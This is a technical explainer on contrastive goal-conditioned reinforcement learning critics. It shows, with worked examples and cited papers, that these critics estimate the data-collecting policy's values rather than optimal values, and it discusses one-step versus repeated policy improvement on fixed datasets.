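# Behavior-policy dependence of contrastive goal-conditioned value estimates

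## Goals, future states and contrastive critics

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to choose actions. At each time step the agent observes the state s of its surroundings and chooses an action a. The surroundings then move to a new state s′, partly by chance. For a robot arm, the state might be the angles of the joints and the position of a block on the table, and the action a set of motor commands. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. In the standard problem, the agent receives a number called the reward at every step and looks for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

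Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning replaces the single reward with a family of tasks, one for each goal. A goal g is a state that the agent should reach, such as one where a block is in the left-hand bin, and the policy takes g as a second input. One network can then perform many tasks, and nobody has to write a reward function for each.

An agent can learn while it acts, or it can learn offline from a fixed dataset of trajectories, which are records of states and actions in order. An offline learner cannot try actions out. The behavior policy, β, is the rule that chose the actions in the data. It is often a mixture of rules, such as those followed by ten human operators with different habits or by successive versions of a partly trained program.

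Contrastive reinforcement learning is a family of methods for learning to reach goals from such records. In *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a network, called the contrastive critic, to distinguish states that followed a given state and action from states drawn at random. They proved that the resulting scores amount to a value function. More recently, Park, Son and colleagues (2026) built on this approach in *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* to train an agent that stacks up to eight cubes without rewards or demonstrations.

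### The future-state distribution

Suppose the agent is in state s, takes action a, and follows β from then on. Now pick a random later moment, t steps ahead, with probability (1−γ)γ^(t−1) for t = 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is the geometric distribution, the same as tossing a biased coin after every step and stopping with probability 1−γ. The state in which the agent finds itself at that moment is random, and its distribution is the future-state distribution, also known as the discounted state occupancy:

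p^β(g | s, a) = (1−γ) · Σ γ^(t−1) · P^β(the state at step t is g | s, a), summed over t ≥ 1.

At γ = 0.9, the next three states get weights 0.1, 0.09 and 0.081, and the average look-ahead is ten steps. The weights over all future states add up to 1. *Contrastive Difference Predictive Coding* (Zheng, Salakhutdinov and Eysenbach, 2023) uses this convention. Other papers, including the one from 2022, start the sum at the present state or include an extra factor of γ. For a given state and goal, these variants change the value of every action in the same way, so the ranking of actions does not change.

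The formula becomes very simple when the goal is absorbing, meaning that the agent never leaves it. If the agent arrives after exactly k steps, every term before k is zero and every term from k onward counts in full:

(1−γ)(γ^(k−1) + γ^k + γ^(k+1) + …) = γ^(k−1).

With γ = 0.9, arrival in one step gives 1, in five steps 0.656, in ten steps 0.387 and in twenty steps 0.135. The quantity therefore depends on both how likely the agent is to arrive and how soon. Certain arrival after twenty steps (0.135) gives a lower value than a one-in-four chance of arrival after five (0.164). These figures assume that the agent stays at the goal once it arrives. If it passes through at step ten and never comes back, the value is only 0.1 × 0.387, or about 0.039.

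In continuous spaces, such as the positions of a robot, p^β(g | s, a) is a probability density. The chance of hitting one exact point is zero when the motion is random, and Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2020) point out in *C-Learning* that a reward for exact hits would then give every policy a value of zero. A density avoids this problem. It can exceed 1, and integrating it over a small region around the goal gives an ordinary probability.

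### From reward to probability

A Q-value is the expected discounted sum of rewards after taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. Most reinforcement learning methods estimate Q-values to choose actions. Eysenbach and colleagues define a Q-value for reaching a goal g by setting the reward to (1−γ) times the probability that the next state is g.

The goal-conditioned Q-value equals the discounted probability of reaching the goal (Proposition 1 of Eysenbach and colleagues), which follows from expanding the sum of discounted rewards. The first reward contributes (1−γ) times the probability of being at g after one step. The second carries a discount of γ and, averaged over the states the agent might be in by then, contributes (1−γ)γ times the probability of being at g after two steps. The third contributes (1−γ)γ² times the probability for three steps, and so on. These terms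 add up to the future-state distribution at g.

The identity allows any method for estimating probabilities to estimate Q-values from data without rewards. But it holds separately for each policy, so the future-state probabilities under one policy give that policy's Q-values.

### Training a contrastive critic

The critic is a function f(s, a, g) that returns a number. Usually one network maps the state and action to a vector φ(s, a), a second maps the goal to a vector ψ(g), and f is the inner product of the two vectors, which is large when they point the same way. Training repeats four steps.

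1. Draw a state s and the action a that followed it from the dataset.
2. Draw a number of steps t from the geometric distribution, go t steps further along the same trajectory, and take the state found there. This is the positive example.
3. Draw negative examples: future states that belong to randomly chosen state–action pairs.
4. Adjust the networks so that f is high for the positive and low for the negatives.

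The simplest choice for step 4 is binary classification. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the score f into a probability that the candidate is a real future state, and training maximizes log σ(f) on positives plus log(1 − σ(f)) on negatives. A batch of pairs needs no separate negatives, because the positive of each pair serves as a negative for all the others.

What does a perfect classifier output? Positives land on g with probability p^β(g | s, a), and negatives with probability p(g), the overall frequency of g among future states in the data. Shown equal numbers of each, the best possible classifier answers "real" with probability p^β(g | s, a) / (p^β(g | s, a) + p(g)). Setting σ(f) equal to this and solving gives the optimal critic:

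f(s, a, g) = log [ p^β(g | s, a) / p(g) ].

Suppose the agent reaches the goal with discounted probability 0.3 after turning left and 0.15 after turning right, and the goal makes up a fraction p(g) = 0.1 of all future states. The optimal scores are then log 3 ≈ 1.10 for left and log 1.5 ≈ 0.41 for right. If p(g) were ten times smaller, both scores would rise by log 10, and left would still score log 2 higher than right. For a fixed goal, log p(g) is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect which action the agent chooses. When scores are compared across goals, however, a rare goal scores higher than a common one that the agent is equally likely to reach.

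One could also fit the future-state distribution directly with a density model. Eysenbach and colleagues tried this as a baseline. It did best on a maze task whose goals were two coordinates, but did poorly when goals had many dimensions. Classification avoids modeling the whole distribution.

The definition assumes that trajectories run forever, but real ones end. When a draw in step 2 would overshoot the end, implementations commonly restrict it to the states that exist and rescale their weights to add up to 1. *Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan et al., 2026) shows that if the trajectory ended because the robot fell or crashed, this rescaling makes the moments just before the failure look like unusually good routes to whatever was nearby. With L states left, the true weights add up to only 1 − γ^L. At γ = 0.9 and L = 5 that is 0.41, so rescaling inflates the value of those last states by a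 factor of about 2.4; with fifty states left, the inflation is negligible. The paper's correction restores the missing weight, and it improved survival across twelve simulated navigation and locomotion tasks.

### InfoNCE and its extra factor

Many current systems use a different loss, InfoNCE, which *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) introduced for speech, images, text and control. The network is trained to identify the one positive among N candidates. Candidate i, with score f_i, gets the probability e^(f_i) / Σ e^(f_j), and the loss is the negative logarithm of the positive's probability.

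Adding the same constant to all N scores leaves those shares unchanged. The loss therefore cannot fix the overall level of the scores for a given state and action, and the optimal critic is

f(s, a, g) = log [ p^β(g | s, a) / (p(g) · c(s, a)) ],

where c(s, a) can be any positive function. Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, had analyzed the trade-off in a language setting. The binary loss pins the level down but needs a network flexible enough to represent it for every input. The ranking loss, of which InfoNCE is an instance, asks less of the network and leaves the level open.

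This is a problem for choosing actions because c depends on the action. In the example of the left and right turns again, if c is 1 for left and 1/4 for right, the exponentiated scores become 3 and 6. The agent then turns right, but the InfoNCE loss is as low as before.

Several methods aim to keep the factor c(s, a) from affecting the choice of action. Eysenbach and colleagues add a small penalty on the squared logarithm of the summed exponentiated scores, which pushes c toward one constant for all states and actions. Zheng and colleagues note that the average of e^f over randomly drawn future states equals 1/c(s, a), so one can estimate the factor and divide it out. Park and colleagues train the critic to identify which of many state–action pairs led to a given goal. The leftover factor then depends only on the goal, so it drops out of the choice of action just as p(g) does. Bortkiewicz,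 Pałucki and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Algorithms and Research*, train the critic to identify both the goal and the state–action pair. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, add an extra class for the case in which every candidate is random and prove that this fixes the level of the scores. Once the factor no longer varies with the action, the action with the highest score for a goal is the one with the highest p^β(g | s, a), up to errors in training.

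### Monte Carlo and temporal-difference estimates

The four-step recipe is a Monte Carlo method: it learns from what followed in whole recorded trajectories. The alternative, temporal-difference (TD) learning, rests on the fact that the future from here is the next state plus the future from there:

p(g | s, a) = (1−γ) · P(s′ = g | s, a) + γ · E[ p(g | s′, a′) ].

A TD learner takes the observed next state s′ from the data and uses its own current prediction for everything after it. It can therefore learn from single transitions, but errors in its predictions feed back into its training targets. A Monte Carlo learner has no such feedback, but it needs long stretches of data, and many of them when the events it predicts are rare and distant. A TD learner can also draw the next action a′ from any policy, and its prediction is then about that policy. A Monte Carlo learner cannot substitute another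 policy, because the recorded trajectory fixes every later action.

Learning future visits this way goes back to Dayan's *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (1993). His successor representation is a table that holds, for each pair of states, the expected discounted number of visits to the second when the agent starts from the first and follows a given policy. After each observed step from s to s′, the TD rule moves the row for s a little toward one visit to s plus γ times the row for s′. The table is the future-state distribution, except that it is scaled differently, counts the present state and does not condition on a first action. Contrastive critics extend the idea to images and continuous states, which a table cannot hold, and Zheng and colleagues have combined TD and contrastive learning in a TD version of InfoNCE.

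### Whose future?

The superscript β in the formulas comes from step 2 of the recipe, which takes the positive example from later in a recorded trajectory. The behavior policy chose every action after the first on the way there. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their method "only estimates the Q-function for the policy that collected the data". If that data came from an agent pursuing many different goals, the estimate also averages over those pursuits. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) defines the distribution of future states over stored trajectories from a whole history of policies, so the distribution does not correspond to any single policy.

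Suppose a dataset contains walks through a town by someone who always stops for coffee. From a certain corner, this person takes twenty steps to reach the station and then stays there. A direct walk would take five steps, beginning with the same first step. At γ = 0.9, the behavior value of that step is 0.135. This is the discounted probability of reaching the goal if the behavior policy continues afterwards. The step's optimal value, the same probability if the best goal-reaching policy continues instead, is 0.656. A perfectly trained Monte Carlo critic estimates 0.135, and more walks by the same person will not move the estimate toward 0.656. An agent trying to reach the station has to rank its actions with that critic, so it matters which policy the critic's estimates assume.

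## Whose behavior the critic describes

A small example, the fork, shows how much an action's behavior value can differ from its optimal value. An agent at A can turn left or right. Left leads to B, where one action leads to the goal G and another to a dead end, X. Right leads through C and D to G, with no further choices. The agent never leaves G or X once it arrives, and γ is 0.9. In the recorded data, the demonstrator goes from B to G on 5% of its visits to B and to X on the other 95%.

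Turning right reaches G after three steps no matter who is acting, so its behavior value and its optimal value are both γ² = 0.81. Turning left reaches G after two steps if the agent continues from B to G. The optimal policy always continues, so the optimal value of turning left is γ = 0.9. The demonstrator continues only one time in twenty, so the behavior value is 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045. A perfectly trained critic therefore scores turning right higher than turning left by log(0.81/0.045) = log 18 ≈ 2.89, and an agent that follows the critic takes the longer route.

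A more reliable demonstrator can still produce the wrong ranking. If it goes on from B in a share q of visits, left is worth 0.9q, which exceeds the detour's 0.81 only when q is above 90%. At 85%, left is worth 0.765, so the detour still looks better. In general, left is worth qγ and the detour γ², so q must exceed γ. At γ = 0.99, the setting in the 2022 experiments of Eysenbach and colleagues, the demonstrator would have to go on in more than 99% of visits, because the detour's extra step lowers its value by only 1%.

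### Three values for one action

A demonstrator may go on to G so rarely because it is clumsy, or because it was trying to get somewhere else. Datasets for goal-conditioned learning usually include behavior aimed at many goals. Suppose that the data contain 320 visits to B after a left turn at A. In 300 of them, the demonstrator wanted to reach X, and did. In the other 20, it wanted to reach G, but it succeeded in only 16 and ended up at X instead in 4. It therefore reached G in 16 of the 320 visits, or 5%.

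Let π(a | s, h) denote the probability that the demonstrator chooses action a in state s while pursuing goal h. When the demonstrator is a program, h is the goal the experimenter commanded. "The value of turning left if you want to reach G" can then mean three things, depending on who acts after the turn.

| Value | Who acts after the first action | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commanded value | The demonstrator, pursuing G | 0.72 | 0.81 |
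| Behavior value | The demonstrator, pursuing whatever it was pursuing | 0.045 | 0.81 |
| Optimal value | The best policy for reaching G | 0.9 | 0.81 |

The commanded value of left is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, because the demonstrator succeeds at B in 16 of the 20 visits in which it is trying to reach G. Only the optimal value ranks left first. Considering only those 20 visits removes most of the error at the fork but does not correct the choice, because the demonstrator's 80% success rate is below the 90% threshold.

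By definition, the optimal value is at least as high as the other two. The commanded value is usually higher than the behavior value, but it doesn't have to be. For example, a half-trained robot might knock a block into the left-hand bin more often when aiming for the right-hand bin than when aiming for the left-hand one.

In *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations*, Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025) also ask whether learned temporal distances, which estimate how hard it is to get from one state to another, reflect the policy that collected the data or the best one. They define the optimal value by maximizing over policies separately for each goal, and note that no single policy is generally optimal for all goals. At B, the best policy for G and the best policy for X choose opposite actions.

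After a left turn, the behavior values of B, G and X are 0.1, 0.045 and 0.855, which sum to 1 because they are the probabilities of one future-state distribution. The optimal values are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, which sum to 1.9, so no future-state distribution has those probabilities. A Monte Carlo critic therefore cannot learn the optimal values for all goals, whatever the records contain, unless the best policies for the different goals agree.

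### What pooling does to the critic

The optimal critic satisfies e^f = p^β(g | s, a) / p(g), where β is the average policy in the data when the data were collected in pursuit of many goals. Lemma 4.1 of Eysenbach and colleagues shows that multiplying e^f by p(g) gives the Q-value of this average policy, not the Q-value of the policy commanded to reach g.

The reason is that the critic's inputs do not include the goal that the demonstrator was pursuing. For the pair (A, left), training draws its positive examples from all 320 trajectories, and 300 of those run into X. From the critic's inputs, nothing distinguishes these trajectories from the other 20, so the best possible classifier matches the overall frequency:

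p^β(g | s, a) = Σ P(h | s, a) · p^π(·|·,h)(g | s, a), summed over the pursued goals h.

Here P(h | s, a) is the share of the data at that state and action in which the demonstrator was pursuing h. For the left turn, this gives (20/320) × 0.72 + (300/320) × 0 = 0.045, the behavior value in the table.

One could give the critic the pursued goal as an extra input, or train it for G only on trajectories that aimed at G. It would then estimate the commanded value, but from 20 trajectories instead of 320. In *C-Learning*, Eysenbach and colleagues describe this as the main weakness of their Monte Carlo version, which loses a key benefit of goal-conditioned learning because experience gathered while commanding one goal cannot train the classifier for another. Pooling lets goals share data again, but it changes the quantity the critic estimates.

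The full C-learning algorithm shares data without this change because it uses temporal-difference learning. For the recorded step from A to B and a candidate goal G, the algorithm ignores the demonstrator's action at B and draws one from the policy in training, with G as the commanded goal. The 300 trajectories to X remain useful because they show that a left turn leads to B, whatever the goal. If the policy in training goes from B to G 80% of the time, the estimate for left is 0.72. If it learns to do so every time, the estimate rises to 0.9. Eysenbach and colleagues proved that the procedure converges to the optimal policy with a finite table of states and actions. The data must still include the step from B to G, but the demonstrator need not have taken it often.

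The two methods look alike and share an author, but they estimate different probabilities. C-learning estimates how likely the policy commanded to reach g is to get there, whereas the 2022 form of contrastive reinforcement learning estimates how likely the agent is to get there when it might be following any of its commands. In a footnote, Eysenbach and colleagues call the two objectives "subtly different". In the fork, the two estimates differ by a factor of 16 for the same demonstrator.

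In their experiments, this difference did not determine which method performed better, as C-learning beat the basic contrastive method on three tasks and lost on others. This may be because the agents kept collecting new data as they improved. Once an agent mostly reaches the goals it aims for, its behavior values improve too. A Monte Carlo critic trained on a fixed dataset does not get this correction. Zheng, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, note that temporal-difference learning can in theory recover the optimal value even from a fixed dataset. The proof by Eysenbach and colleagues that their method improves the policy relies on an extra filter, which discards trajectories whose probability would have been very different if the agent had been aiming for the state it reached.

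The statements above assume a perfectly trained critic, but a real one can also get the behavior policy's values wrong. Singh (2026), in *Goal Retrieval versus Action-Value Ordering*, tested whether critics could tell real future states from unrelated ones and whether they could rank actions for a fixed state and goal. A perfect critic would do both equally well. On eight simulated tasks, the critics were nearly faultless at identifying future states. To test action ranking, Singh built a two-dimensional problem with known values and took the action each critic scored highest among 256 candidates. The standard inner-product critic's choice was worth 0.98 less on average than the best candidate, while a random choice was worth 0.57 less. In 94% of cases, the critic's choice was outside the range covered by the data. More data or better training could in principle fix these errors, but the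 gap between 0.045 and 0.9 in the fork would remain.

### One intention per trajectory, or a new one at every step

So far "the average policy" has meant a mixture: the demonstrator picks a goal, pursues it to the end of the trajectory, and picks another for the next. There is a second way to average. One can ignore trajectories altogether, look at each state separately, and count how often the data contain each action there. This gives an ordinary policy that depends only on the present state:

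π(a | s) = Σ π(a | s, h) · P(h | s), summed over the pursued goals h.

Behavioral cloning, which trains a network to imitate recorded actions, produces this policy when the network is not given the goals. Eysenbach and colleagues state that the averaged future-state distribution is equivalent to that of this single policy, citing Ziebart's 2010 thesis. This equivalence does not hold in general for the distribution the critic learns, though it does hold for another.

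A classic theorem shows that a single policy without memory can exactly reproduce the discounted state-action visit counts of many trajectories, even if each trajectory follows its own policy. At each state, the memoryless policy chooses each action in proportion to its discounted visits there. Borkar proved this for countable state spaces in 1988, and *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) extends the result to more general ones. In *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022) prove a version that also covers problems without discounting, as long as the visit counts do not become infinite in an unmanageable way. They apply it to data from a program that changes its policy as it learns, treating each trajectory's policy as a random draw from the program's history.

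These counts run from the start of each trajectory, whereas the critic's distribution starts from a particular state and action, often partway through a trajectory. Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024) prove in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* that the equivalence can fail in that case. In their counterexample, two policies pass through a shared state and then diverge.

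Adding a second entrance to B in the fork illustrates the same point. Suppose that equally many trajectories reach B from A and from a new starting state, E, and that 5% of those from A, as before, and 95% of those from E go on to G. Overall, half the trajectories at B go on to G, so the single policy does so with probability 0.5. Under that policy, a left turn at A is worth 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. But only 5% of the recorded trajectories that turned left at A reached G, so the critic's value for that turn is still 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045.

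The two descriptions agree when success is measured from the start. Half the trajectories reach G at a rate of 5% and the other half at 95%, so the overall rate is 50%, the same as the coin toss gives. The theorem holds, but the value of turning left is off by a factor of ten.

Monte Carlo training estimates the mixture, 0.045. It takes its positive example for (A, left) from later in the same trajectory, so the demonstrator's intention at A still affects what happens at B. Lemma 4.1 holds under this reading, because its proof needs only the distribution that the positive examples come from. But the result cannot be treated as the Q-value of a policy that sees only the present state. A temporal-difference learner that draws its next actions from a cloned policy would estimate 0.45, and the two estimates would differ even with unlimited data.

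Ghugare and colleagues describe the difference between the recorded trajectories and the cloned policy in terms of a hidden context, which may be a goal, an instruction or the user's identity. The context is drawn once for each recorded trajectory and stays fixed, whereas the cloned policy in effect draws a new one at every step. The policy can therefore start with the behavior for one context and finish with the behavior for another.

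Laroche and colleagues give a similar warning. Their example has a single state and two actions, staying and leaving. A policy that stays exactly once and then leaves needs memory to track whether it has already stayed. At γ = 0.9, a memoryless policy that leaves with probability 0.9/1.9, or about 47%, at every step has the same discounted visit counts, but some of its trajectories end at once and others continue for many steps. Laroche and colleagues point out that this difference can matter for methods that learn from whole trajectories, and that the value of a state is not clearly defined for a policy with memory. In the extended fork, for example, the chance of reaching G from B is 5% or 95%, depending on how the trajectory reached B.

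The two averages agree for the critic's purposes if the way a trajectory reached a state gives no further information about what the demonstrator does next. This is true of data from one memoryless policy and of data in which the recorded state includes the pursued goal. It is also true of the original fork, because the left turn at A was the only way into B, and the behavior value there is 0.045 with either average. It is probably not true of a large dataset from ten operators with different habits, since the first few seconds of a trajectory may be enough to identify the operator.

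The mixture weights P(h | s, a) depend on the action as well as the state, so an action can gain value from the kind of demonstrator that tends to choose it. Suppose the agent at A can turn left by pressing either of two buttons with the same effect. By habit, the demonstrator presses the first button when it wants to reach G and the second when it wants to reach X. The recorded futures then give the first button a value of 0.72 and the second a value of 0, even though pressing the first button does not cause anyone to go on to G from B. Under the single memoryless policy, both buttons are worth 0.045, because the agent reaches B either way and the policy there does not depend on which button it pressed.

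The buttons differ only in what they reveal about the demonstrator's later choices. The demonstrator may also know something about the surroundings that the learner can't observe, such as the wind. *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Bo and Zhang, 2026) shows that in this case the records can be misleading even about where an action leads, and the critic does not recover the behavior policy's true value.

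## What one step of policy improvement can and cannot repair

An agent with a contrastive critic can depart from the demonstrator by taking the action with the highest behavior value in each state. This is one-step policy improvement. The agent's choices change, but the values it uses are still estimates of what happens if the behavior policy is followed after the chosen action.

The resulting policy, called the greedy policy, is never worse than the policy whose values it uses. The value of following β from state s, V(s), is the average of β's Q-values, Q(s, a), over the actions β might take, and an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. Acting greedily once and then following β is therefore at least as good as following β throughout. The same argument applies in the next state, s′, so acting greedily twice is at least as good as acting greedily once, and so on:

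V(s) ≤ max Q(s, a) = E[r + γV(s′)] ≤ E[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)] ≤ …

After n greedy steps, β's remaining contribution is multiplied by γ^n, which shrinks to zero as n grows, leaving the value of the greedy policy. The proof requires exact values, so it does not cover a critic with errors.

In the fork, one step of policy improvement corrects the choice at B but not the choice at A. At B, the action that leads to G has a behavior value of 1, because it arrives in one step, and the action that leads to X has a value of 0. The greedy agent therefore always goes from B to G, whereas the demonstrator did so 5% of the time. At A, the agent compares 0.045 for left with 0.81 for right and takes the detour.

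A second evaluation corrects the choice at A. The greedy policy always continues from B to G, so under that policy a left turn is worth 0.9 and a right turn is still worth 0.81. An agent that is greedy with respect to these values turns left. Policy iteration alternates evaluation and improvement, and with finitely many states and actions it reaches the optimal policy. A route with several unreliable choices in a row may need one round for each choice. A Monte Carlo critic cannot carry out the second evaluation on the old data, because 95% of the recorded futures after a left turn end at X.

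One step of policy improvement is enough if, in every state the greedy policy visits, the action with the highest behavior value also has the highest optimal value. The values can still be far off. A demonstrator who takes ten extra steps on every route multiplies all the values by 0.9^10, or about 0.35, which leaves their ranking unchanged. One step fails at the fork because the demonstrator is unreliable on only one of the two routes.

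### Better than which policy?

The theorem compares the greedy policy with β, which for a contrastive critic is the behavior policy averaged over all the goals in the data. Someone who wants the agent to reach G would rather compare the greedy policy with the policy commanded to reach G, which can be better.

Suppose the collecting policy follows its commands perfectly. Of every 100 trips that turn left at A, 5 have G as their commanded goal and 95 have X. Other trips, commanded to reach D, turn right, pass through D and continue into G, because the corridor has no other exit. The behavior values are the same as before, so the greedy policy for G turns right and scores 0.81. This is worse than the collecting policy, which turned left when commanded to reach G and scored 0.9. The theorem still holds because the greedy policy improves on the average policy, whose value for G at A is about 0.43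 if half of all trips turn left.

Eysenbach and colleagues give a guarantee for the commanded policy in Lemma 4.2. It assumes finite tables of states and actions, a perfectly trained critic and a filter on the training examples. The filter compares the probability of a trajectory's actions under the goal the policy was pursuing with their probability under the state it reached, and discards the example if

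| π(actions | pursued goal) / π(actions | reached state) − 1 | > ε.

The lemma then states that, for every goal commanded during data collection, one round of contrastive reinforcement learning satisfies

value of the new policy ≥ value of the old policy − 2γε/(1−γ).

In the example, the policy commanded to reach G never turns right. The corridor trips would have had probability zero if G had been the goal, so the filter discards them as evidence about G. In the remaining data, no right turn leads to G, but five in a hundred left turns do. The new policy therefore turns left, continues from B to G and scores 0.9 again.

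The filter succeeds here by removing the rival route, but it does not correct the value of turning left, which stays near 0.045. This causes a loss in a slightly different example, where there are no trips to D and the policy commanded to reach G turns right once in a hundred trips. Every trip that reaches G was aimed at G, so the filter keeps them all, and the value of turning right is again at least 0.81. The filter also keeps the 95 trips to X, because they reached their intended goal, and these hold the value of turning left down. The greedy policy therefore turns right and scores 0.81, below the old policy's 0.899, even though the lemma guarantees no loss when ε = 0.

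The gap is in a step of the proof that requires the policies for different goals to have nearly the same chance of reaching G after a left turn. Here the chances are 0.9 and 0. A stricter filter that also dropped the trips to X when the critic learns about G would close the gap, but it would lose most of the benefit of pooling.

Even then, the lemma is useful only if ε is very small. Values in a finite problem are probabilities, so they cannot exceed 1. The loss term is 18ε at γ = 0.9 and 198ε at γ = 0.99, so at γ = 0.99 the lemma gives no useful bound unless ε is below about 0.005. The ratio in the filter is also a product over steps. If each action is just 1% more likely under one goal than under the other, the ratio reaches 1.64 after fifty steps. A filter strict enough to make the bound useful would discard most long stretches in which the policy was not aiming for the state it reached.

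Eysenbach and colleagues found that filtering could hurt performance and left it out of their main experiments, so the lemma describes a different algorithm from the one that produced their results. The filter comes from *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022), which tested it on a simulated navigation task, where it did no harm. That paper's main experiments also omitted the filter.

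### Imitation can make a policy worse

Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues were studying a simpler way to learn from the same records, which they call outcome-conditioned behavioral cloning. It treats each recorded action as the right one for reaching whatever came later in the trajectory, and trains a policy to imitate it. There is no critic. With perfect training, the policy chooses actions in proportion to

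β(a | s) · p^β(g | s, a).

A greedy agent looks only at the second factor. The imitator also favors actions that the demonstrator took often, for whatever reason.

One of their test problems has a single state, so no later actions matter and the behavior value equals the optimal value. For one of the goals, the first action succeeds with probability 0.3 and the third with probability 0.4. One greedy step picks the third action, which is optimal. If the pooled data contain the first action twice as often as the third, because it is used for other goals, the imitator takes the first action 60% of the time and succeeds with probability 0.34. If the policy already always chose the third action when commanded to reach this goal, training lowers its success rate from 0.4 to 0.34.

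Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues prove that imitation does at least as well as the average policy but can do worse than the commanded policy. They also prove that repeating the imitation can make the policy worse in every round. More data and larger networks do not help, because the policy is learning to match the wrong distribution.

As a remedy, Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues divide the imitator's probabilities by those of a policy cloned without goals, which leaves a quantity proportional to the Q-value, and use this quantity to reweight the commanded policy. The median gain was only 3% on a standard set of goal-reaching tasks. When they skewed the data so that 95% of actions were deliberately poor choices, the gain was 149%, and when they skewed the goals, it was 62%. They suggest that the standard tasks may be accidentally easy because the data are spread so evenly. In a small navigation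 problem where one goal was commanded nine times as often as the other, plain imitation learned a near-optimal route only to the frequent goal.

### The step on a fixed dataset

A greedy step on a fixed dataset has a further problem: the action with the highest score may be one that the data never contain, so that its score is a guess. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore add a behavior-cloning term when they train the policy offline. The policy maximizes

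(1−λ) · f(s, a, g) + λ · log π(recorded action | s, g).

The first part rewards actions that the critic scores highly, and the second keeps the policy close to the recorded actions. At λ = 1 only the second part remains, and the method becomes outcome-conditioned imitation. Smaller values of λ let the policy move further toward the action the critic scores highest.

In 2022 they tested this on AntMaze, a benchmark in which a simulated four-legged robot must walk through a maze to a goal. The table gives success rates in percent. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) is a temporal-difference method that learns values only from recorded actions.

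| Maze and dataset | Goal-conditioned cloning | Contrastive with cloning term | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 65.4 | 79.8 | 87.5 |
| Small, diverse | 60.9 | 77.6 | 62.2 |
| Medium, play | 58.1 | 72.6 | 71.2 |
| Medium, diverse | 67.3 | 71.5 | 70.0 |
| Large, play | 32.4 | 48.6 | 39.6 |
| Large, diverse | 36.9 | 54.1 | 47.5 |

The contrastive method beat cloning on all six datasets, by a median of 15 percentage points. Since cloning is the same objective with λ = 1, this is good evidence that a partial step toward the critic's preferred actions improves on imitation alone. The method also beat IQL on five of the six, but that is weaker evidence about one step versus several, because the IQL runs did not relabel trajectories with the goals they happened to reach, and the contrastive method depends on this relabeling. The contrastive runs also used five critics and trained the policy on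 the lowest of their scores.

In *Stabilizing Contrastive RL*, Zheng, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) tested their method on a real robot arm, training on recorded household manipulation and specifying each task with a single goal image. On the two harder tasks, moving a spoon and pushing a can, their method succeeded in 60% of attempts, while goal-conditioned cloning and a goal-conditioned version of IQL made no progress. On a simple reaching task, the methods did about equally well. Each rate comes from ten attempts, so the 60% is rough, but the gap between their method and the others on the harder tasks is large.

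The robot result does not show what one step can do, because Zheng, Eysenbach and colleagues used the temporal-difference form of the contrastive objective, which can evaluate a policy other than the one that collected the data. Much of their gain also came from engineering choices such as normalizing the network's layers and initializing its last layer with extremely small weights. The cloning term overfit, so they randomly cropped the images to counter this.

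### The case for stopping after one step

A second evaluation can repair the choice at A, but Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) argued in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* that stopping after the first is often better on fixed datasets. They estimated the behavior policy's Q-values and made one restrained improvement. One version draws several actions from a cloned behavior policy and takes the one with the highest value. They compared the results with the best published scores of methods that keep alternating evaluation and improvement.

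One step of policy improvement did best on most of the simulated walking and hand-manipulation tasks. The cleanest comparison used one-step, multi-step and continually updated versions of the same code. On a one-legged hopper with data from a mediocre policy, these versions scored 83.3, 53.0 and 54.2 respectively, where 100 is roughly expert performance.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues trace the failures of repeated improvement to two causes. One is that the improved policy takes actions that are rare in the data, so the second evaluation has fewer relevant examples to learn from. The other is that each improvement tends to pick actions whose values are overestimated, and the next evaluation spreads those errors to earlier states. In the fork, the second evaluation needs only the transition from B to G, which the data contain, but in a continuous space the data may not contain the corresponding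 action.

Random data were the exception. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running task, the best repeated method scored 35.4 with data from random actions, while the best one-step version scored 6.9. Brandfonbrener and colleagues recommend one step when the demonstrator is already fairly good but the data cover few alternatives, and repeated improvement when the dataset is large and covers many actions. This agrees with the ranking rule, because a competent demonstrator that reliably finishes what it starts distorts the order of the actions less than a random one does. But their tasks give a reward at almost every step, so they are a weak test of problems like the fork, where an early choice depends on a later one.

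Several small moves can also replace one large move without new evaluation. In *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, Choi, Cho and Hong (2026) trained a chain of policies, each kept close to the previous policy instead of to the recorded actions. On nine simulated locomotion tasks, a chain of four averaged 69.1 against 66.6 for a single move when the total permitted movement was small, and 79.9 against 41.9 when it was larger. Part of the difference may come from the critic, since the first policy in the chain also supplied the actions for the critic's training targets. With critics whose training did not depend on the policy, longer chains helped on some datasets and collapsed on others. At A, a chain would change nothing, because every policy in it would use the same critic, which gives left a value of 0.045.

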